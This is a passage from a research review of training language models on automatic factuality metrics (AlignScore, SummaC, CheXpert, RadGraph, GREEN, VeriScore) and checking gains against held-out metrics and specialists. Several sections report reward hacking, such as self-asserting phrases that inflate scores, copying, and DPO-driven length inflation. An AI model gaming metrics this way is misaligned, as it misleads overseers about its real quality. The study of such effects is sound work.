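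Ye and colleagues trained four models on XSum and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. They scored the models' summaries with AlignScore and with FactCC, an older entailment classifier that scores each summary as a whole. They also reported ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, and had ChatGPT compare the trained model's summaries with the base model's.

| Data and model | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Win rate over base model |
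|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| XSum, LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| XSum, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 → 94.2 | 43.2 → 65.6 | 25.8 → 22.4 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 → 93.8 | 30.9 → 46.0 | 26.8 → 22.3 | 46.8% |
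| TL;DR, LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 84.1 | 15.6 → 15.1 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 → 90.9 | 66.7 → 75.8 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 40.8% |

BART, with 406 million parameters, gained the most, with increases of 24.7 AlignScore points on XSum and 9.3 on TL;DR. LLaMA and DeepSeek gained at most 2.6. The models' starting points explain the difference better than size does, since GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is larger than LLaMA-3.2, with 3 billion, and gained 16.1 points on XSum. BART and GPT-J had first learned to imitate XSum's poorly supported reference summaries, so they had many errors to correct, whereas LLaMA and DeepSeek were only prompted and started with AlignScores above 80. The AlignScore figures are slightly inflated because Ye and colleagues report the better of two pairing methods for each model. With the other method, GPT-J's gain on XSum would have been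 11.2 points.

The fall in ROUGE-L in all eight rows is hard to interpret. On XSum, less overlap with the references may be an improvement. The raters for Roit and colleagues found 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported, a smaller share than for any model they rated. Roit and colleagues' weak-penalty model also lost ROUGE while its summaries got better.

ChatGPT's preferences are less encouraging. With 500 comparisons per dataset, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so BART roughly tied with its base model, as did GPT-J on TL;DR, and the other five results are losses. DeepSeek on XSum gained 0.7 AlignScore points but lost 61% of its comparisons. These comparisons test general quality, because ChatGPT was asked which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant detail, and to consider faithfulness only when both were poor. It usually explained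 its preference for the base model's summaries by saying they had more detail. When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look only for factual errors, it judged many more summaries correct after training than before. Both results would make sense if the trained models became more faithful by writing less, as T5 had.

In contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lowered AlignScore on TL;DR by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for LLaMA. Yet ChatGPT preferred the RLHF summaries to the metric-trained ones in 57% to 61% of comparisons. Roit and colleagues had already found that, on the same dataset, an earlier RLHF model's summaries were no more often entailed by the source than its base model's, and were a third longer (37 words and punctuation marks against 28).

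Ye and colleagues did not have people rate any of the summaries. They also did not report how much SummaC and SBERTScore themselves rose, so we can't tell what share of the training gain carried over.

### How much the metrics share

The held-out metrics closely resembled the training metrics. SummaC, AlignScore and FactCC all use entailment models. AlignScore and SBERTScore also both average the best matches in the source, so part of a gain on AlignScore might come from errors the two metrics share.

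When Ye and colleagues trained models on SummaC alone, AlignScore fell in 7 of 16 runs. Training on SBERTScore alone lowered it in 6 of 16. Training on both metrics raised AlignScore in every run, with or without the removal of pairs on which they disagreed. This is some evidence that SummaC and AlignScore don't make all the same mistakes, since training on SummaC alone should otherwise have been enough. AlignScore and FactCC can disagree too. An older method, which always prefers the beam-search summary, raised FactCC in all eight combinations of model and dataset but lowered AlignScore in four. The rise in both scores for all eight of Ye and colleagues' models is therefore some evidence that the summaries became more consistent.

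Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for the shared errors directly. They searched the summaries that each metric scored highest for characteristic word pairs and found the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that only asserts its own accuracy, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither contains information about a particular article.

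When these phrases replaced the real summaries, they scored over 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, under SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval (a T5-based evaluator). Adding them to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked for its effect, adding a phrase raised the AlignScore of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. Part of such a rise is arithmetic, since the phrase alone scored 0.93 and averaging that with the original sentence's score would give 0.63.

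Scores changed little on two metrics, a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to rate consistency and QuestEval, which is based on question answering. QuestEval's stability doesn't show that it is a good metric, because its scores also didn't improve when people corrected a summary's errors.

Ye and colleagues trained on SummaC and tested mainly on AlignScore, and both metrics are on the vulnerable list. An effect of 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale is larger than six of the eight AlignScore gains in the table. BART probably did not learn to write "the document discusses", since DPO could reinforce only what was already in the sampled summaries, and those differed by a few words. But the phrases show that something other than content moves both metrics in the same direction, and BART could have learned a subtler cue of that kind from the training pairs and scored higher on AlignScore because of it.

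Later work has extended the stress tests but has not repeated this one. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing or simplifying. AlignScore and a simpler version of SummaC were particularly unreliable. MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier, though both did poorly on harmless negations. AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when it received two extra sentences of context on each side of the retrieved evidence. It also gave much lower scores to general statements that draw on many parts of a story or judgment. The study had no human ratings to compare with.

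Language models used as judges look like the better held-out test. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, find that they commonly correlate best with human judgement. But they can make a mistake similar to the classifier's about Kevin O'Malley. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements. In 3.1% of cases it rated a summary that was true but contradicted the article above one that matched it, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes more generally that findings about consistency can depend on whether the check uses only the source or also outside knowledge.

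### Real gains and gains from copying

Copying is the simplest way to raise all of these scores. Ramprasad and Wallace found that, for most metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence from the article to a faulty summary raised its score at least as much as correcting the fault did. Unlike an empty phrase, a copied sentence also satisfies human raters, because it is faithful to the article. We therefore can't tell from the raters' agreement whether a model has become better at summarising or has only started to copy. *FEQA* (2020) had already observed that models make factual errors more often as they move away from the source's wording.

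Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a control for the effect of copying on faithfulness. They measured copying by *coverage*, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. They then sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a set of news sentences and headlines, into quarters by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each. None of these models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so together they show how much copying alone can increase it. Three annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles. A method achieves higher *effective faithfulness* only if its summaries are more faithful than the control's at the same coverage.

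| BART model, Gigaword | Coverage | Faithful, by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All data (base model) | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss Truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and DAE trains only on the words that a factuality detector labels as supported. They scored 3.8 and 3.0 points higher than the base model, respectively. Linear interpolation between the four control models gives 87.8 at Loss Truncation's coverage and 87.5 at DAE's. Both methods score slightly below these values, by less than the sampling error.

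On Gigaword, Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that such improvements come mainly from more copying seems too strong. Loss Truncation's extra copying accounts for only about 0.6 points along the control line. The base model was oddly unfaithful for the amount it copied, nearly 4 points below the line, and the two methods closed most of that gap. The control does show that a model trained the ordinary way on the third quarter of the data does about as well as either method, and it copies less than the base model.

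Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes the four control models' summaries of an article and picks the one with the least copying that a checker, fine-tuned on human labels, accepts as faithful. It beat the line by about 2.5 points. When human judgements replaced the checker, the same kind of selection reached 98.0% faithfulness at a coverage of 63.6. The four summaries therefore nearly always included a faithful one in fresh wording, and the checker's mistakes limited the selector.

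The control also gives a rough estimate of how much copying contributed to the T5 results. Coverage rose 6.1 points, from 68.9 for the base model to 75.0 for the weak-penalty model. On Gigaword, each added point of coverage brought 0.47 points of faithfulness on average, and 0.74 where the rise was steepest. At those rates, copying would explain 3 to 5 of the 29 points that the raters confirmed. XSum is a different dataset with stricter raters, so the estimate could be well off, but it would have to be too low by a factor of six or more for copying to explain the whole gain. The copied stretches also stayed very short, which is more consistent with removing unsupported words than with lifting phrases from the article.

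Ye and colleagues report neither coverage nor length, so such an estimate can't be made for BART's 24.7 points. FactCC scores would not reveal copying, because Ladhak and colleagues found that they rise with coverage too.

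## Clinical text judged by medical specialists

The human raters discussed so far were not specialists in what they read. The Prolific workers who checked medical answers for Tian and colleagues had only a Wikipedia article to check them against, whereas doctors can compare a text with the patient's record or X-ray. Most studies involving doctors focus on chest X-rays, because hospitals have large archives of reports to train on and the reports cover a fairly short list of findings.

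### A reward made from a checklist of findings

A radiologist's report describes the image in a findings section, then summarizes the main points in a few lines called the impression. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to write the impression from the findings. Some of the same researchers had found factual errors in about 30% of such summaries in an earlier study.

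The reward relies on the CheXpert labeler, a rule-based program that reads a report and decides whether each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, is present. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the model's impression and on the one the radiologist had written, then counted matching labels:

s = (observations with the same label in both) / (observations compared)

For reports from Stanford's hospital, the comparison covered nine observations, leaving out rare and ambiguous ones. A generated impression that misses a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and adds a pneumonia the radiologist did not report would score 7/9, or 0.78. The score s measures agreement with what one radiologist chose to mention, so a true finding that the radiologist left out counts as an error.

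The full reward adds an equally weighted ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the radiologist's impression. At each step the model samples an impression, and the advantage is that impression's reward minus the reward of the one the model would write greedily. Training also gives a small weight to imitating the references, which helps keep the text readable.

The share of matching labels is a poor way to compare finished models, because a model that never mentions a rare disease will still usually match on that label. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each observation and averaged the scores. The table shows the results at Stanford and at Rhode Island Hospital.

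| Reward | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Findings F1, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Findings F1, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L only | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Findings only | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L never received a reward for correct findings, so findings F1 is a held-out metric for that model. Its findings F1 still rose by 7.3 points at Stanford, compared with 8.6 for the model trained on both rewards, so most of the improvement didn't require a factual reward.

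### What two radiologists preferred

Zhang and colleagues then gave two board-certified radiologists 50 examples from Stanford. For each example, the radiologists saw the full findings section and three unlabelled impressions in shuffled order, one each from the original radiologist, the base model and the model trained on both rewards. They ranked the three on fluency, on factual correctness and completeness, and on overall quality, with ties allowed.

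| Trained model compared with | Question | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fluency | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Base model | Factual correctness | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Base model | Overall quality | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Radiologist's impression | Fluency | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Radiologist's impression | Factual correctness | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Radiologist's impression | Overall quality | 44% | 17% | 39% |

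The gain on the automatic score carried over to specialists, at least in direction. On factual correctness, the trained model's win rate against the base model was 17 percentage points higher than its loss rate. If the radiologists' 100 judgements were all independent, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be about 13 points. If the two radiologists always agreed, there would in effect be only 50 judgements, and the margin would be 18 points, just enough for the interval to include zero. The 20-point lead on overall quality is uncertain in the same way, with a margin between 17 and 24 points. The loss on fluency is the clearest result, since the 26-point deficit is well outside its margin of 11 to 16 points.

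Some of that loss may come from an improvement, which is that the trained model used one stock phrase less often. On Stanford's development set, the base model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its impressions, whatever the findings were. The trained model did so in 24%, and radiologists in 17%. A stock phrase reads smoothly even when it is wrong, and a model that names specific findings has more chances to write awkwardly. But some of the awkwardness was simply worse writing, as in one of the trained model's sample impressions, which ends "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration".

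The radiologist's own impression scores 1 on s by definition, so no model can beat it on that metric. But the two radiologists who judged every impression against the findings section thought the model's was more correct in 23% of comparisons and the radiologist's own in 28%. A single human reference is therefore an imperfect standard, and some of what the reward penalizes as error is only a difference between doctors.

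The radiologists did not rate the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so their rankings cannot isolate the effect of the factual reward. They may have been responding mostly to improvements that any reward based on the reference would have brought.

### From one clinical metric to others

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) addresses a harder task, writing the findings section from the X-ray itself. The reward uses RadGraph, a set of reports in which radiologists marked the body parts, the observations (labeled present, absent or uncertain) and the links between them. A model trained on these annotations turns reports into graphs, and the reward is an F1 score for the overlap between the generated report's graph and the reference report's graph.

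The strictness of the match matters considerably. The "partial" version counts an item if the same word has the same label in both reports and is linked to something in both or in neither. The "full" version also requires the link to have the same type and lead to the same word. The table compares both versions with the base model on MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays and reports. CheXbert F1 measures agreement on five findings as labeled by CheXbert, a neural network that does the same job as the CheXpert labeler. The entity score counts medical terms shared with the reference, except in sentences that contradict it, and BLEU-4 measures overlap in short word sequences.

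| Metric | Base model | Trained on partial match | Trained on full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph, partial match | 20.2 | 34.7 | 31.6 |
| RadGraph, full match | 15.3 | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| CheXbert F1 | 44.8 | 62.2 | 51.4 |
| Entity score | 26.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| BLEU-4 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 25.3 | 26.5 | 25.9 |

Training with either reward raised every held-out metric, so the gains were not limited to RadGraph. But although the two trained models scored almost the same on the full match, they differed by nearly 11 points on CheXbert. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the full match was too strict. About 80% of the links produced by the model trained on it did not match the reference, and the reward gave no credit for partly correct links.

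The RadGraph reward cannot be used alone because it does not measure grammar. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a model trained only on entities tends to produce lists such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They therefore gave equal weight to BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their vector representations. Some of the gains in the table may be due to BERTScore.

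Another side effect, harder to spot from the scores, is that the partial-match model almost never produced an observation that RadGraph would label uncertain, and none of those it did produce matched the reference. In 30% of the cases where the reference expressed doubt, the model stated that the finding was definitely present or absent. Uncertain findings are rare in the training reports, so ignoring them lowers the reward only slightly, but a doctor who reads "pneumonia" will act differently from one who reads "possible pneumonia".

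Two board-certified radiologists also compared reports for up to a hundred X-rays, and on average they favoured the RadGraph-trained model over one that other researchers had trained on the entity score. This is evidence that one factual reward is better than another, but it doesn't show how much either model improved on a base model.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, measured the trade-off between wording and findings directly. Their reward is a weighted sum,

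R = p₁ · BLEU-1 + p₂ · F1, with p₁ + p₂ = 1,

where BLEU-1 measures the overlap in single words and F1 the agreement on CheXbert's 14 findings. The weights change at random during training, and the model receives them as an input, so a user can set the balance afterwards. On MIMIC-CXR, moving all the weight from BLEU-1 to F1 lowered BLEU-1 from 41.6 to 39.2 and raised F1 from 31.6 to 35.3. In a sample report, the wording-weighted setting left out a mildly enlarged heart that the findings-weighted setting included.

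The trade-off is small compared with what both settings gained. Xiao and colleagues started from a system that scored 35.3 on BLEU-1 and 27.6 on F1, so even training purely for word overlap came with a 4-point gain on findings, though part of this may come from changes to the network. This matches the effect of ROUGE-L in the Stanford experiment. When the reference is a good report, matching its wording more closely also reproduces many of its facts. The radiologists' "preferences" that Xiao and colleagues aim to meet are weights on automatic scores, not choices that radiologists made.

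### Longer reports from preference pairs

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, applied preference training to CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes reports from chest X-rays. CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 images. A metric scored each one against the radiologist's report, and the highest- and lowest-scoring reports formed a preference pair. The metric was either GREEN, which uses a language model to grade radiology reports, or BERTScore, which has no medical knowledge built in. Hein and colleagues then trained CheXagent on the pairs with DPO and four related algorithms.

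With the training settings that gave the best GREEN score, the reports grew much longer. The base model's reports averaged 56 words and the radiologists' 58. After DPO the average was 140 words, and even a version of DPO with a length penalty reached 112. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, either exactly or in other words. The preferred and rejected reports in the fixed training pairs differed in average length by only 6.9%, so DPO amplified a slight tendency in those pairs far beyond what was typical of them.

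To choose better settings, Hein and colleagues divided a report's GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the reference's whenever the report was longer. A score of 0.40 for a report twice as long as its reference counts as 0.20. They did not rebuild the pairs, but DPO's reports averaged 69 words with settings chosen this way. The table gives the resulting GREEN scores and the average of four CheXbert F1 scores, which neither kind of training used.

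| CheXagent after training | GREEN, pairs from GREEN | CheXbert, pairs from GREEN | GREEN, pairs from BERTScore | CheXbert, pairs from BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.249 | 47.9 | 0.249 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.325 | 51.4 | 0.285 | 53.7 |
| DPO with length penalty | 0.320 | 48.1 | 0.283 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 0.326 | 49.3 | 0.283 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 0.328 | 51.7 | 0.304 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 51.5 | 0.291 | 53.1 |

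When GREEN ranked the pairs, all five algorithms raised GREEN scores by about 30%, but the gain on CheXbert ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 points. The gain on the training metric therefore did not predict how much would carry over. Ranking the pairs with BERTScore, the cruder metric, also led to better CheXbert scores than ranking them with GREEN, for every algorithm. Hein and colleagues suggest overoptimisation as a possible reason, because GREEN was the metric that rewarded length. CheXbert would not have detected the repetition directly, since it records a finding once however often the report mentions it.

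The newer CheXagent-2 started with higher scores and gained less. After training on pairs from GREEN, its GREEN score rose from 0.326 to 0.387 and its CheXbert average from 55.1 to 56.4. Only one of the four F1 scores in that average had a statistically significant change. Its reports grew from 47 words to 61, close to the length of the radiologists' reports.

The evidence from specialists is very limited. One board-certified radiologist colour-coded correct and incorrect statements in reports on three X-rays, which the researchers picked as interesting. For one X-ray, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides and wrongly described parts of the lungs as clear, and the trained version corrected both errors. Hein and colleagues write that their work needs a larger reader study to be complete, but the revised version of the paper does not report one.

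Preference pairs meant to improve a model's diagnoses can also change its wording. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, criticise the common practice of treating the radiologist's report as preferred and the model's as rejected. The two reports differ in phrasing and word order as well as in findings, so DPO may train the model to sound like a radiologist. In their alternative, GPT-4o rewrites the model's report to match the radiologist's facts while keeping the model's phrasing. The pairs for CheXagent mostly avoid this problem because the same model wrote both reports, though the preferred and rejected reports still differed in length.

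### Infertility treatment plans

In the radiology studies, what evidence there is from specialists points the same way as the metrics. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, report the opposite. They began with OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, and 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model first learned by imitation to write out its reasoning and then give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GRPO training followed, with the reward

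r = 0.2 · (infertility type) + 0.3 · (treatment strategy) + 0.3 · (drug regimen) + 0.2 · (starting dose)

The first three terms are 1 if the model's choice matches the patient's chart and 0 if not. The last term scores the dose of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. It is 1 if the dose is within 25 international units (IU) of the chart, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. A plan with the right type and strategy, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 IU off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. This reward scores only a few final fields in a form, so it is not a general factuality metric. The reasoning does not affect the score, even if it is full of false statements.

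Liu and colleagues tested the models on 821 other cases. Two specialists in reproductive medicine then rated the answers to 100 cases without knowing which model had written them. They scored reasoning, diagnostic accuracy and treatment feasibility from 1 to 5, and marked whether each answer contained irrelevant or wrong information. They also chose the best of three responses. The third response combined the plan from the patient's chart with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited.

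| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy correct | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen correct | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Average dose error | 43.88 IU | 44.94 IU |
| Reasoning, by specialists | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Diagnostic accuracy, by specialists | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Feasibility, by specialists | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Irrelevant or wrong information, by specialists | 18.5% | 15.0% |
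| Chosen as best response | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The specialists chose the charted plan in the remaining 22.6% of cases. Liu and colleagues call the pattern an "alignment paradox", in which training improves the measured outcomes but makes the model less convincing to doctors. They describe the finding as exploratory, and the numbers justify at least that much caution.

There was hardly any gain on the automatic metrics to carry over. Across 821 cases, GRPO training produced about 22 more correct strategies but 11 more incorrect regimens, and the dose error grew slightly. Average accuracy over the three categories rose from 76.69% to 77.14%. The improvement in strategy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with the charted diagnosis, which was not part of the reward, improved more, with exact matches rising from 16.1% to 20.3% as judged by a language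 model.

The specialists' scores barely changed either. None of the three differences was significant after correction, and 62% of all scores were 4, which leaves little room to tell two models apart. The specialists showed a much clearer preference when choosing the best response. Excluding cases where the charted plan won, they chose the earlier model 66% of the time, which was significant. But one specialist chose it 77.5% of the time and the other 54%, which is indistinguishable from chance on fewer than 100 cases. So the main evidence for the paradox is one specialist's clear preference. Both specialists also co-wrote the paper, though blinding should have limited any bias.

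Answers whose dose, regimen or strategy matched the chart received almost the same feasibility scores as those that did not, differing by at most 0.07 on the five-point scale. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the plan as a whole. The chart may also record only one of several acceptable plans, since doctors and hospitals favour different treatments. Either way, a model could raise this reward a good deal without becoming more useful to these two doctors.

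In the same study, a model trained with DPO chose the right strategy in 75% of cases after one pass through the preference pairs, but in 12% after two. Offline training on fixed pairs worked for Tian and colleagues, but this result suggests that it can fail if it runs too long.

### What specialists notice, and how few took part

The checklist metrics cannot detect several kinds of clinical error. CheXpert's labels record whether there is an effusion, but not its size or side. Zhang and colleagues also counted uncertain findings as present, so changing "pneumonia is likely" to "pneumonia" in an impression would not have lowered the score. They acknowledge that the method misses errors such as a wrong adjective. A radiologist who has the findings section can see all of these. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review by Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), describes a similar gap in summaries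 of hospital stays. Automatic metrics correlated well with human annotations overall but did poorly on errors that take deep clinical knowledge to recognise, including missing information.

Specialists also weigh errors by their consequences. In the infertility study, the raters flagged irrelevant or wrong information 67 times. They considered 55 of these flags harmless, such as an invented breast cyst that didn't change the plan, and 10 potentially unsafe. A metric that counts unsupported claims would weight all 67 equally. A rubric, a list of criteria that doctors write and a language model applies, could add some of this weighting by severity to a reward.

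The panels behind all this evidence were tiny.

| Study | Specialists | Cases | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 radiologists | 50 | Trained model, its base model, human reference |
| Delbrouck and colleagues | 2 radiologists | Up to 100 | Two models trained on different factual rewards |
| Hein and colleagues | 1 radiologist | 3 | Trained models and their base models |
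| Liu and colleagues | 2 reproductive specialists | 100 | Trained model, its base model, charted plan |

Reducing the margin of error on the Stanford result for factual correctness to 5 points would take about 650 independent comparisons, more than six times as many as the radiologists made. More cases alone would not be enough, because two doctors can disagree as much as the infertility specialists did. They gave the same score only 41% of the time, and their weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all scores are the same, but two measures that allow for this reached only 0.26 and 0.32. With only two raters, it is hard to separate differences between models from the doctors' differing tastes.

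## Long answers trained on VeriScore

Chen and colleagues trained a model to write more factual long answers, using VeriScore both as the reward during training and as the test afterwards. They had no human raters and instead asked language models which of two answers was better. *Only Say What You Know* and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) both compare their own methods with a VeriScore reward, so the weaknesses of that reward affect more than one paper.

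Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Existing ones did badly on factuality. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points below that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning step, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below that of Qwen-2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspected that developers had rewarded reasoning mainly in mathematics and programming, and they set out to reward it for factual answers instead.

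The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Llama 4 generated 7,000 questions of the kind people ask chatbots, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of these, the base model wrote ten answers each, following two worked examples in which the reasoning goes over names and dates and drops the uncertain ones. The most precise answer to each question went into supervised fine-tuning. GRPO used the other 4,000 questions, with four answers per question and one pass through the set. VeriScore scored only the final answers, not the reasoning.

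### The reward, term by term

An answer scores −1 if it does not keep its reasoning and its final reply in separately marked sections. Every other answer scores

r = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

where S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all extracted claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

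The first term is a smoothed version of factual precision. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents a division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. If an answer makes one claim and it is supported, plain precision is 1.00 and the smoothed term is 0.50. If 45 of 50 claims are supported, plain precision is 0.90 and the smoothed term is 0.88. This prevents a model from getting a high score by stating a single safe fact. Amatya and colleagues, who re-ran the method for about a tenth of the training steps, point out that the term favours the answer with more claims whenever precision is equal. This effect shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows. Cutting an answer from 50 claims to 25 at the same precision lowers the term by less than 2 points.

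The second term rewards detail, but because it is logarithmic, each further supported claim adds less reward than the one before. Going from 30 to 40 supported claims adds 0.28 to the natural logarithm, which raises the reward by 0.003 at λ = 0.01 and by 0.03 at λ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 for their main model, so the headline results come from a reward without this term.

For the third term, the base model is the judge. It reads the question and the trained model's answer, writes its own answer, and decides which is better. The prompt tells it not to check facts or let length influence its decision. Leaving out fact-checking keeps the judge's work separate from VeriScore's, and an 8-billion-parameter model would be a poor fact-checker anyway. The main model has μ = 0.1, so the judge's approval counts as much as 10 points of smoothed precision.

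### Results on six benchmarks

The table compares the base model with the main model. Each win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the base model's. The last column shows the DPO baseline, which Chen and colleagues trained on pairs ranked by precision.

| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
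| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% | 33.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% | 32.5% |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% | 30.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% | 35.0% |
| Average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% | 37.8% |

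Precision rose by at least 19 points on every benchmark, and the number of supported claims did not fall on any. Chen and colleagues report a 23% rise in supported claims, but it may be closer to 20%, because they give the base average as 23.5 and the six base figures average 24.1. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 10.9 points of the 23.1-point gain in precision, but it cut the average number of supported claims to 17.5. GRPO added the other 12.2 points and raised the number of supported claims above the base model's.

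Chen and colleagues write that the model lost no helpfulness, and the win rate seems to support this on average. But nearly all of the win rate's margin above 50% comes from LongFact and the biographies, and the other four benchmarks average 50.4%. LongFact is also the benchmark closest to the training data, because Llama 4 was given questions from another part of LongFact as examples when it wrote the training questions.

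GPT-4o's preferences are weak evidence of factual accuracy. QwQ won 68.0% of its comparisons with Qwen-2.5-32B despite lower precision, and DeepSeek-R1 won 55.0% against DeepSeek-V3 despite lower precision and fewer supported claims. A win rate above 50% therefore doesn't confirm the factual gain. It is useful here because it reflects whether the answer addresses the question, which VeriScore doesn't measure.

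The DPO model did far worse on that point, losing most of its comparisons on all six benchmarks. It would have looked successful on VeriScore alone, with an average precision of 67.8, almost the same as the GRPO model's, and 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the base model's.

### What each part of the reward changed

Chen and colleagues also trained GRPO models with parts of the reward switched off. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

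| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
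| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims rose by 6.5, so the total fell only slightly, from 45.6 to 40.1. But the model won only 43.5% of its comparisons, and Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the correct facts had less to do with the question. The ablation doesn't match their report elsewhere in the paper that training on factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty.

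QwQ's success makes it plausible that GPT-4o preferred answers with the confident false details that training removed, but this can't explain much of the drop. Training removed almost as many unsupported claims from the main model, which still won 54.4%.

Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5, the highest of any setting, and supported claims to 38.3, but it lowered the win rate to 36.9%, the lowest of any setting. Chen and colleagues examined the answers more closely and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. GPT-4o judged this model clearly worse than the main one, even though it scored clearly better on both of VeriScore's measures.

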